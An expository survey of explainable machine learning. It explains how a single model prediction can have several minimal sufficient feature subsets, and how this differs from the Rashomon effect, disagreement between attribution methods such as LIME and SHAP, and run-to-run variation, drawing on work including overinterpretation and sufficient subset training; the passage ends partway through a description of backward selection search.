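# Multiple sufficient explanations of one model prediction, and whether sampling-based attribution finds them

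## Sufficient subsets, attribution scores and the Rashomon effect

A trained model is a function f that takes the features of one case and returns a prediction. For a loan application, the features might be the applicant's age, credit score and bank balance; for a photograph, they are pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels. Training adjusts the function until its outputs fit past data, and the function is then fixed. Explaining the prediction f(x) for an input x means working out which features of x were responsible for it. Often there is more than one correct explanation, because several different parts of the input would each have been enough to produce the same output.

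A sufficient subset is a set of features that, when held at their values, preserves the prediction even if the other features change or are removed. An attribution score is a number assigned to a single feature for its contribution to the prediction. The best-known scoring methods estimate these scores by random sampling. LIME runs the model on randomly altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature joins a group of other features, averaged over the orders in which the features could join. RISE hides random parts of an image and gives high scores to the pixels that tend to be visible when the model's output is high.

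### A loan with three explanations

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, use a loan model small enough to check by hand. It approves an application when

(age > 20 and purpose = education) or (credit score > 700) or (bank balance > 50,000).

The applicant is 30, wants the money for education, and has a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000. The model approves.

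If the credit score is fixed at 750 and everything else varies, even an 18-year-old with an empty account who wants to buy a car gets the loan, so {credit} is sufficient. {bank} is sufficient by the same reasoning. Age alone is not sufficient, because a 30-year-old who wants a car and has a score of 600 and a balance of 1,000 is refused. Purpose alone is not sufficient either, because an 18-year-old student with that score and balance is also refused. Age and purpose together are sufficient, but removing either one leaves a subset that is not.

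Four features make 16 subsets. Thirteen are sufficient, and the three that are not are {age}, {purpose} and the empty set. Most of the thirteen contain unnecessary features. For example, {credit, bank} remains sufficient if either feature is removed, and {age, purpose, credit} remains sufficient if both age and purpose are removed. Only {age, purpose}, {credit} and {bank} contain no unnecessary features.

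Suppose the lender tells the applicant only about {age, purpose}. The statement is true, and the applicant can rightly conclude that age and purpose mattered, but almost any further conclusion is unsafe. The applicant might wrongly suppose that asking for a car loan would have meant a refusal, when the credit score would have secured the loan anyway. The applicant might also think that the credit score played no part, or a smaller part than age. Biradar and colleagues point out that the credit score is arguably more relevant than age, since it suffices alone, whereas age needs purpose as well. An applicant told only about {credit} might wrongly fear that a fall to 650 would lead to a refusal. The lender would refuse only if the credit score and balance conditions both failed, along with either the age or the purpose condition.

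The example is artificial in that anyone can read the three alternatives directly from the rule, where the word "or" separates them. A neural network doesn't list its alternatives this way, so finding them requires a search.

### Definitions

Write N = {1, …, n} for the features, X for the set of all possible inputs, and x_S for the values that the input x has on a subset S of N. Let v(S) = 1 when S preserves the prediction f(x), and v(S) = 0 when it does not. "Preserves" needs a test, which has to specify what happens to the features outside S. The strictest test lets them take every possible value:

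v(S) = 1 if and only if f(y) = f(x) for every y in X with y_S = x_S.

A subset S is *sufficient* if v(S) = 1. It is *minimal* if, in addition, v(T) = 0 for every proper subset T of S. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal sufficient subset under the strictest test. The *explanation set*, M(x, f), is the collection of all minimal sufficient subsets of one prediction of one model, under a stated test. For the loan,

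M(x, f) = { {age, purpose}, {credit}, {bank} }.

A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any of its features makes it insufficient, so minimal subsets can differ in size. {age, purpose} is minimal even though it has twice as many features as {credit}.

Under the strictest test, a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added, because fewer features are left free to vary. More generally, v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is contained in T. This makes it easy to check whether a sufficient subset S is minimal. If removing any single feature makes S insufficient, then no smaller subset of S is sufficient either. Looser tests, such as painting the missing pixels grey, do not guarantee that a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added.

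The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where the features would be players and v would record which coalitions win. Biradar and colleagues note that abductive explanations correspond to minimal winning coalitions. Shapley values come from the same theory, so the two forms of explanation have a common ancestry, but they carry different information. One of the scores that Biradar and colleagues study, the Deegan-Packel index, shows the difference well because it starts from the complete explanation set and involves no sampling. Each feature i gets

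φ_i = the sum of 1/|S| over all S in M(x, f) that contain i.

For the loan, age and purpose each get a score of 1/2, and credit and bank each get 1. A second rule approves the loan if the balance exceeds 50,000, or if the credit score exceeds 700 and the applicant is either over 20 or borrowing for education. For the same applicant, the minimal sufficient subsets are now {bank}, {credit, age} and {credit, purpose}. All four features get the same attribution scores as before, but the credit score is sufficient alone only under the first rule. So even exact attribution scores may not determine which features are sufficient alone and which are sufficient only in combination.

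### Breiman's Rashomon effect

People discussing several equally good explanations usually use the word "Rashomon", which causes a good deal of confusion. Breiman (2001) introduced the term to statistics in the essay *Statistical Modeling*. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people testify about the same violent incident and, as Breiman tells it, report the same facts but very different stories. Breiman's Rashomon effect is the existence of many different equations, within one class of functions, that all have about the same minimum error rate.

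In the main illustration, an analyst wants the best regression equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three imaginary ones. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation implies a different set of important variables. Breiman also trained a neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

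Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a formal set. Choose a class of models F, a loss function L that measures error, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε },

where Z is a random case together with its true outcome and E is the average over the population. The reference might be a decision rule already in use at a hospital. Since nobody can compute the population average, Fisher and colleagues also define an empirical version that uses the average loss on the sample.

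Other papers define the Rashomon set slightly differently. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) caps the loss itself, so the set can be empty if the cap is very low. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a relative tolerance around the best loss observed. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that researchers tend to tailor the definition to their study's purpose. In all these versions, the members of the set are models.

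Models that predict loan default about equally well can rely on different features. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model to predict default on a 23-feature dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. Test accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%. For the better models, they scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss by 18% in boosted decision trees and by 1% in an additive risk model. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised it by 23% in logistic regression and not at all in the additive risk model. These figures are averages over many applicants and do not explain any single decision.

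Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the effect to noise in the outcomes and expects less of it where labels are certain, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Multiple sufficient subsets can exist without noise. The loan rule has three sufficient subsets, even though it is deterministic and fully known.

### Four things that get confused

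Two explanations of what looks like the same decision can differ because they come from different good models, different explanation methods or different runs of one method, or because the prediction has more than one sufficient subset.

**Many models.** Laberge and colleagues trained five small neural networks on the same artificial data, with nearly equal errors. They designed the data and chose an input so that two of the features had exactly symmetrical roles. SHAP still ranked the second feature above the first in four of the networks, and reversed the order in the fifth, which had the second-lowest error. Laberge and colleagues therefore keep only the statements about importance on which every good model agrees, which leaves some pairs of features unranked. This is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the data, but the other four networks are irrelevant to an applicant whose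 decision came from one particular network.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) did this on a larger scale in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a news-classification dataset, varying only the initial weights, and kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy. These networks had almost identical outputs, but their attribution scores for the same inputs differed widely in most comparisons, especially comparisons of the lists of top features.

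A variation on the loan example shows how the Rashomon effect differs from having several sufficient subsets. Suppose nearly everyone in a bank's records with a credit score above 700 also has more than 50,000 in the account. A model that checks only the score and a model that checks only the balance would then be about equally accurate, so both would belong to the Rashomon set. For the applicant above, the first model has one minimal sufficient subset, {credit}, and the second has one, {bank}. An analyst who explains both models gets "credit" and "bank", which are also two of the answers that the original rule yields on its own. Under the original rule, both answers are true of the model that made the decision, whereas with two models only one of them is.

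In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) kept the model and the input fixed and changed the explanation method. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all interviewees thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

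Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these answers. One of these, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. They compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. On a news classifier, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top patches. The researchers ran the sampling-based methods until the scores settled, or with far more samples than earlier work had recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement.

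Müller and colleagues then asked whether the same pairs of methods disagree on every model. For each model, they ranked the pairs from most to least agreeing, and they compared these rankings across models. When they measured agreement by top features, the average rank correlation between models ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the dataset and the measure, often with a large spread. Which methods disagree therefore depends partly on the model, so a practitioner cannot assume that two methods that agreed on one model will agree on another.

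None of these measures can distinguish an error from a real alternative. If one method ranks the credit score first for the loan applicant and another ranks the balance first, feature agreement for k = 1 is zero, although each of these features suffices on its own. It would also be zero if the second method ranked age first, and age alone does not suffice.

LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so a second run on the same model and input can give different scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a refused loan applicant for whom two runs produced top-three lists with no feature in common. This does not show that the lists are two sufficient subsets, because SHAP did not test whether holding the features in either list fixed would preserve the refusal.

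**Many sufficient subsets.** One prediction can have several sufficient subsets even when the model, the input and the test of sufficiency are fixed. This multiplicity is a property of the function f at the point x. It does not come from comparing models or methods, and it would remain if every computation were exact.

| Many… | What stays fixed | What varies | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| good models | data and task | the trained model | Rashomon effect, model multiplicity |
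| explanation methods | model and input | the method | disagreement problem |
| runs of one method | model, input and method | the random draws | run-to-run variation; "numerical stability" in Müller and colleagues |
| sufficient subsets | model, input and test of sufficiency | the subset | explanation set |

Any of the four can occur without the others. A prediction with only one sufficient subset can still get conflicting scores from LIME and SHAP. A deterministic method gives the same output on every run, however many sufficient subsets the prediction has.

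### What "Rashomon" and "multiplicity" refer to

Most of these authors, including Breiman, Fisher and colleagues, Laberge and colleagues, and Müller and colleagues, use "Rashomon" to refer to models. Hwang and colleagues use "Rashomon effect" as another name for model multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on the subject, uses the term in the same way. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the prediction. A single decision by a single model usually has several such explanations, and some textbook writing on them calls this a Rashomon effect too.

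The term "explanation multiplicity" has a less settled meaning. Ganesh and colleagues use it for explanations that conflict across the models of a Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it the same way, for two equally accurate models whose attributions contradict each other on the same input. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) applies the term to several equally plausible explanations of the same sample, but its formal definition also compares two models. Hwang and colleagues mean variation between runs of one explanation pipeline. Their pipeline can include retraining the model, so they use separate random seeds for the training and the explainer to compare the two sources of variation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) comes closest to describing many sufficient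 subsets. It fixes the model and the input, but it groups differences between explanation methods with differences within one method.

The newest term is the most misleading for present purposes. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, defines a "Rashomon Explanation" for a system in which language models write explanations in ordinary prose and then use them to make predictions. In Li's notation the set is

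{ E : d(E, E_S) ≤ θ and f_E is in the Rashomon set },

where E is a written explanation, E_S is the true explanation of how the features relate to the outcome, d is a distance between the two, and f_E is the model that results when E becomes part of the input. An explanation qualifies if it is close to the truth about the data and helps a model predict almost as well as the best one. In a test on simulated credit scores, adding the true formula to the prompt cut GPT-4o's typical error (root mean squared) from 5.97 to 0.81.

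Li's set contains explanations, but membership does not depend on sufficiency. Each explanation E has its own model f_E, so the model is not fixed. Explanations in Li's set are judged against the relationship in the data, whereas {credit} is a correct explanation of the loan decision even if credit scores are unrelated to who repays. The set M(x, f) is a Rashomon set of explanations only by analogy with Breiman's idea, with subsets in place of models and the requirement v(S) = 1 in place of a low error rate.

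### The question with the model and the input fixed

With f and x both fixed, we want to know which minimal sufficient subsets the prediction has, how many of them a search has found, and whether sampling-based scores reveal them. For the loan, checking 16 subsets answers the first question. The German Credit data, a standard set of loan applications that Krishna and colleagues also used, has 20 features and so more than a million subsets. Under the strictest test, showing that a subset is sufficient means proving that the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. LIME and SHAP avoid that work by sampling. If one run ranks the credit score first and the next ranks the balance first, the change could occur because each feature is sufficient on its own, or it could come from the random draws alone.

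## Choosing what counts as sufficient

The loan model cannot run on a form with blanks. To test whether the applicant's purpose alone was enough, we must fill in the age, credit score and balance, and how we do so can change the answer. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort existing methods by this choice. Some insert fixed values, some draw values at random, and some require the prediction to hold for every value in a range.

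### The loan under three tests

The baseline test takes the missing values from one fixed input z. A subset S is sufficient if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x),

where (x_S; z_rest) has the features in S from x and all others from z. Each check costs a single run of the model, so the test is practical even for inputs with thousands of features. For images the baseline is often plain grey or black. For language models such as BERT it can be the mask token, which stood in for hidden words during training.

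Suppose the baseline is a 40-year-old applicant who is borrowing for a car and has a credit score of 600 and a balance of 1,000. Keeping only the real applicant's purpose produces a 40-year-old who is borrowing for education. The model approves because the baseline's age meets the age condition. {purpose} is therefore sufficient, {age, purpose} is no longer minimal, and the explanation set becomes {purpose}, {credit} and {bank}. Changing the baseline's age to 18 restores the original set. If the baseline's credit score is 720, the model approves even when none of the real applicant's values are kept, so the only minimal sufficient subset is the empty one.

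The probabilistic test replaces the single baseline with a distribution D of inputs:

Pr( f(z) = f(x) given z_S = x_S ) ≥ π,

with z drawn from D and π a threshold such as 90%. Amoukou and Brunel, in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, call the left-hand side the same decision probability. Suppose 95% of applicants are over 20, 10% are borrowing for education, 30% have a score above 700, 20% have more than 50,000 in the bank, and these facts are independent of each other. The model then refuses an education applicant only when the other three conditions all fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 2.8%. {purpose} preserves the approval with probability 97.2% and passes at 90%. {age} manages 49.6%, hardly more than the 49.3% for an applicant about whom nothing is known. At a threshold of 98%, {purpose} fails and {age, purpose} returns.

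The independence assumption matters because students tend to be young. If only 80% of education applicants are over 20, the figure for {purpose} drops to 88.8%, below the 90% threshold. Drawing ages from all applicants is easier but would still give 97.2%. Amoukou and Brunel point out that computing the probability exactly is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the number of features grows) even for naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers. They estimate it with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and let a case follow both branches whenever a tree splits on a feature outside S.

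The strictest test requires the prediction to hold for every possible value of the other features. {purpose} fails it because the model would refuse a student who meets none of the other conditions, however rare such students are. The test needs no baseline, distribution or threshold, and passing it guarantees the prediction, which makes it attractive for safety-critical systems. However, Amoukou and Brunel note that the guarantee often requires many features, which makes the explanation harder to read. Proving the guarantee for a neural network is also a hard computation, usually done with a specialised solver.

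Bassan and colleagues use the term robust sufficiency for a compromise that lets the other features vary only within a small distance of their actual values. If the distance is too small, the test becomes trivial. For example, if the credit score can move by at most 20 points and the balance by at most 5,000, no allowed change can overturn this approval, so even the empty set is sufficient.

| Test | Minimal sufficient subsets for the loan |
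|---|---|
| Baseline aged 40, failing every other condition | {purpose}, {credit}, {bank} |
| Baseline aged 18, failing every other condition | {age, purpose}, {credit}, {bank} |
| Baseline with a credit score of 720 | the empty set |
| Probability at least 90%, independent features | {purpose}, {credit}, {bank} |
| Probability at least 98%, independent features | {age, purpose}, {credit}, {bank} |
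| Every possible value | {age, purpose}, {credit}, {bank} |

A subset that passes the strictest test also passes with every baseline and every distribution, though a smaller part of it may be enough to pass those tests. Passing one of the other tests doesn't guarantee passing another. Bassan and colleagues checked subsets that Anchors, an earlier search method, had found for handwritten digits. They found that 97.5% of the subsets were still sufficient after small changes to the other pixels, chosen to flip the prediction, 91.1% when those pixels had random values, and only 16.1% when they were black.

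### What looser tests do to the search

Under the strictest test, a search can find a minimal sufficient subset by dropping features one at a time until no single feature can be dropped. Under a probability threshold, this search can stop too early. Suppose a model accepts a form when two boxes match, and people tick each box independently 10% of the time. For someone who ticked both, fixing both boxes guarantees acceptance, fixing either one leaves a 10% chance, and fixing neither gives an 82% chance, because most people leave both blank. At a threshold of 80%, the empty set is sufficient, but a one-at-a-time search never reaches it. For decision trees, a simple and fast algorithm finds a minimal sufficient subset under the strictest test, but *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that the same task is computationally hard under a probability threshold.

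Finding the smallest sufficient subset, rather than a minimal one, is hard under all three tests. For a standard type of neural network, Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete with a baseline and probably much harder with the other two tests. With a baseline or a probability threshold, it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest subset to within a factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the number of features and ε is any number above zero.

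The test for sufficiency can also greatly change the number of explanations. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers sets of features that are sufficient for every input to a model. A model has exactly one minimal set of this kind under the strictest test, but some functions of n features have on the order of 2^n/√n minimal sets under a probability threshold.

Using only recorded cases avoids invented inputs. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) defines a subset as sufficient if every case in the dataset with the same values on that subset receives the same prediction. {purpose} would be sufficient if the model approved every education applicant in the bank's records. However, a subset can also count as sufficient because the dataset has too few comparable cases. If only one applicant has a balance of exactly 60,000, {bank} is sufficient regardless of how the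 model uses balances.

With a fixed list of features, there is always at least one sufficient subset, because keeping every feature leaves nothing to vary. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail for text, proteins and molecules, where one input can be part of another. For example, "great" is a positive review but "not great" is a negative one, so if any words may surround the explanation, even the full review "great" does not guarantee its own label. Weinbauer and colleagues found such conflicts in nine of the ten datasets they checked. In MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained in a molecule with the other label. A weaker test only deletes words or atoms. Some subset always passes it, but the paper identifies tasks where the resulting explanations carry no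 information about the classifier.

### Masked inputs that resemble nothing in the training data

A photograph with 95% of its pixels painted grey is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the model was trained on. Some subsets may therefore pass a baseline test only because of how the model reacts to grey.

The usual form of this objection is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this form is too weak. They reply that there is no ambiguity for one trained model, since the features changed and the output changed with them. A different model, trained on masked inputs, might have responded differently.

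Their own objection is based on readers' expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. That token never occurred in the sentiment training, so the output for it, and any explanation computed from that output, depends largely on the model's state before that training and on the random seed.

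Hase and colleagues therefore put masked inputs into the training data. Each text appears twice in a batch, once whole and once with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens kept. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but the models became much more robust to masking. This approach doesn't help explain a model already in use. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction that works on trained models. Masking can push predictions systematically towards one class, such as "healthy" in a medical classifier, so almost any subset of the input might look sufficient for "healthy" and almost none for "ill". The method recalibrates the output probabilities to remove this skew.

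### Sufficient pixels that mean nothing to people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed how far a baseline test can depart from human judgement by measuring how little of a picture an image classifier needs. They trained three kinds of network (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They masked each pixel by replacing it with the average value over all images. A subset of pixels counted as sufficient if the network still gave its predicted class a probability of at least 99%, which is stricter than requiring only that the predicted class stay the same.

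Carter and colleagues' search method, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers confidence the least, until the whole image is masked. It then restores pixels in reverse order until confidence is back at 99%. The resulting subsets averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, depending on the network, or about 22 to 26 of 1,024 pixels. After they corrected the networks for overconfidence, the average rose only to 2.9% for ResNet20 and 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it rose to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99%.

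ImageNet photographs are much larger, and the original search would have needed about four billion runs of the network for each one, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose 100 pixels to mask at a time. With a threshold of 90%, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average, and those pixels often did not show the object. For a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier treats regions that people find meaningless as strong evidence for a class.

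They tested the "nothing meaningful" part by having four volunteers classify 100 CIFAR-10 images at three levels of masking. With 5% of the pixels visible, about twice the size of an average sufficient subset, the volunteers were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. People get about 94% on whole images. The networks classified the 5% images almost as accurately as whole ones, and with slightly more confidence on average. When the 5% was selected at random, the networks' accuracy fell to chance.

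The position of the selected pixels depended partly on the search. ResNet20's pixels clustered along the bottom border, but moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random. On the same CIFAR-10 images, the gradient-based search found subsets mostly near the edges. Carter and colleagues treat both sets of results as equally valid because every subset passes the test. A map of the pixels behind one of these predictions therefore depends partly on which sufficient subsets the algorithm happened to find.

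Reliance on the background also causes mistakes on whole photographs. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) gives the example of a lemon that a model took for a golf ball because of the grass behind it. Fine-tuning a vision transformer, another type of image network, to rely more on the object and less on the background raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, a test set designed to control for such biases. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 81.5% to 80.3%.

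### What retraining on the pixels shows

Carter and colleagues tested whether the subsets contained real regularities of the dataset or only reflected the networks' overconfidence. They kept the top 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, as ranked by the search, and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks on only these images and evaluated them on test images reduced in the same way.

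| Network | Accuracy on whole images | Retrained on the selected 5% | Retrained on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet after training on 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77.5% for the standard version on whole images. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixel subsets are valid statistical signals, which networks can learn and apply to new images.

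However, the pixels are selected after the first network has processed the entire picture, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal that network's prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that a selector can convey the class by keeping just one feature per image, provided there are at least as many features as classes. For example, it might keep the first pixel for every aeroplane and the second for every car. A second network could then predict the class from the position of the visible pixel and ignore its colour.

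Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, make the argument precise. Let Y be the class, B the mask that records which pixels remain, and x′ the masked image. Write I(A; B) for the information that two quantities share. Then

I(x′; Y) = I(x′; Y given B) + I(B; Y) − I(B; Y given x′).

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. Only the first term on the right measures what the pixel values contribute, and the second measures information from the mask. The third would offset the second, but it vanishes when the mask can be recovered from the image, which is nearly always possible if the hidden pixels all have one fixed colour. Rong and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

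Their masks came from gradient-based attribution methods, so the 80% does not measure the leak in Carter's experiment. However, the results in Carter and colleagues' supplement look very much like a leak. ResNet20 scored 94.9% when trained on pixels that ResNet18 had selected, but only 92.5% when trained on whole images. A network is unlikely to learn more from a twentieth of the picture than from all of it unless the selection conveyed some of what ResNet18 had learned. ResNet18 fell from 95.2% on whole images to 92.5% on ResNet20's selections. In both cases, the accuracy is close to what the network that chose the pixels scored on whole images. Carter and colleagues interpret the same figures as evidence that the signal does not depend on the architecture.

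The random subsets give cleaner evidence because they were chosen without regard to the image, so the mask carries no information about the class. The retrained networks still reached about 50% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing, so scattered pixels that people can barely interpret do carry statistical signal. The further rise to 92% or more reflects both more informative pixels and predictions leaked through the mask, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

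Other networks also classify the selected pixels poorly without retraining. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, reached only 25.8% on them. The subsets still belong in the explanation set because they are sufficient for the first network under the stated test, whether or not they reflect anything in the dataset. It is much less certain that they explain how that network classifies a whole photograph.

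### Training a model to name a sufficient subset

Carter and colleagues reduced overinterpretation by hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. The sufficient subsets grew, and accuracy rose by five or six points on corrupted images but fell by one to three points on clean ones. Bassan and colleagues object that random masking may hide critical features and leaves open which features to mask and how many. In their alternative, sufficient subset training (SST), the model learns to make both choices.

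An SST model has two outputs, the usual prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the subset S. During training, the model processes each input a second time with the features outside S replaced, and the training minimises

prediction error + λ × (disagreement between the two passes) + ξ × (size of S).

A larger ξ gives smaller subsets that fail more often. SST can take replacement values from a fixed baseline, from random draws, or from an adversarial attack that searches nearby values for a combination that changes the prediction. Each choice corresponds to a different kind of sufficiency.

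The main image experiments used the attack. Bassan and colleagues compared SST with three methods that search for subsets after ordinary training. Each cell below gives the average subset size as a share of the image, then the share of test images for which the subset stayed sufficient under attack.

| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 2.4%; 98.1% | 0.9%; 84.6% | 0.2%; 77.3% |
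| Anchors | 9.0%; 97.5% | 20.9%; 86.5% | 20.3%; 88.9% |
| Gradient search | 40.4%; 97.6% | 60.7%; 92.4% | 79.0%; 90.9% |
| SST | 1.4%; 99.3% | 13.0%; 90.4% | 0.5%; 80.9% |

SST is best on both counts only for the digits. On ImageNet its subsets are tiny, but about one in five fails. Its clearest advantage is speed. It took a small fraction of a second per ImageNet picture, while SIS took more than four minutes. SST lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on CIFAR-10, but raised it slightly on the digits.

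The digits also show how much the size of an explanation depends on the test. Subsets trained to be sufficient when random values replaced the other pixels covered 0.65% of the image, about five pixels, and 99.1% of them were sufficient. Subsets trained for a black baseline covered 23.7% of the image, and 96.5% were sufficient. Bassan and colleagues suspect that a fixed baseline pushes the model further from familiar inputs. On text, random replacements required larger subsets than a fixed baseline. For film reviews, SST kept 29% of the words when the mask token replaced the others and 50% when random words did, because a random word can introduce a sentiment of its own. At least 95% of the subsets were sufficient in both cases, and accuracy fell by less than a point.

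SST addresses the out-of-distribution objection by making masked inputs a normal part of training. It may not avoid the leak, however, because the same network picks the features and learns to classify what remains, so it could encode the class in the pattern of pixels it selects. SST also requires training a new model, which takes about twice the usual computation. It returns one subset per prediction, so a loan model trained this way might return {credit} without showing that {bank} would also have been sufficient.

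### Scoring explanations when several regions are valid

Researchers often grade an attribution map with a deletion score. They remove the highest-scoring pixels first and expect the prediction to collapse, which assumes that there is only one explanation. If the map highlights {credit} for the loan applicant and the credit score is deleted, the model still approves because of the balance. The map therefore gets the worst possible score, the same as a map that highlights {age}, which is not sufficient. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with an image in which a highlighted region and everything outside it each lead to the correct prediction.

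Insertion scores penalize alternative explanations less. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* adds features in order of importance until they are sufficient, and counts how many were needed. A ranking that starts with either the credit score or the balance needs one feature.

Singh and colleagues combine both ideas in a score that they call Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). Let Show(S) be the accuracy when only the features in S are visible. For a map that simply marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant, their formula reduces to

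MSI = ½ [ 2·Show(S) − Show(rest) − Show(nothing) ] − (size of S)/n.

For maps with graded scores, Singh and colleagues average over a range of cut-offs. Unlike in ordinary deletion, the features outside S are removed before the deletion begins, so an alternative explanation among them cannot preserve the prediction. With the 18-year-old baseline, {credit} scores ½(2 − 1 − 0) − ¼ = 0.25 and {age} scores ½(0 − 1 − 0) − ¼ = −0.75. The final term penalizes maps that highlight too much. In one of their examples, two maps of the same image had nearly identical insertion and deletion scores, but the MSI score was 0.617 for the compact map and −0.019 for the one that covered most of the picture.

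MSI still penalizes a map for highlighting only one of several sufficient regions. {credit} loses half a point through the term Show(rest) because the other features also suffice, and a map can avoid this loss only by covering enough of every alternative that none remains sufficient. {age, purpose} is a minimal sufficient subset, but it scores 0, the same as highlighting all four features. The score also depends on the cut-off between relevant and irrelevant pixels, and Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off that gives the highest MSI for each model and dataset.

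*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) considers alternatives that arise from redundancy in the data. Its ERI-R score measures how much the attributions shift when two nearly duplicate features are merged, and a score of 1 means they do not shift. This would suit a bank where credit scores and balances rise and fall together. In the loan rule, however, either feature can replace the other even if the two are uncorrelated, because the redundancy comes from the "or" in the rule.

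## Searching for several sufficient subsets in a black-box model

Most image and text classifiers are black boxes. A user can submit an input and see the output, but cannot read a rule from the network's weights. To find a sufficient subset, the user has to submit copies of the input with parts hidden, and there are far too many possible copies to try them all. Even a photograph divided into a coarse 7 by 7 grid has about 563 trillion subsets of patches.

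Four methods search a small part of this space. They all use a baseline test, which replaces the hidden features with average values, a fixed colour or a blur, but they set different conditions for passing it. Here g(S) is the score the model gives the original class when only the features in S are visible, and g(N) is its score on the whole input. Some methods require g(S) to reach a threshold, while others require only that the original class still has the highest score.

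### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced the SIS search that the overinterpretation experiments later used. It returns a collection of disjoint subsets, meaning that no two of them share a feature. For a chosen threshold τ, the collection should have three properties:

- every subset in it is sufficient, so g(S) ≥ τ;
- every subset in it is minimal;
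- the features outside the collection are not sufficient, even all together.

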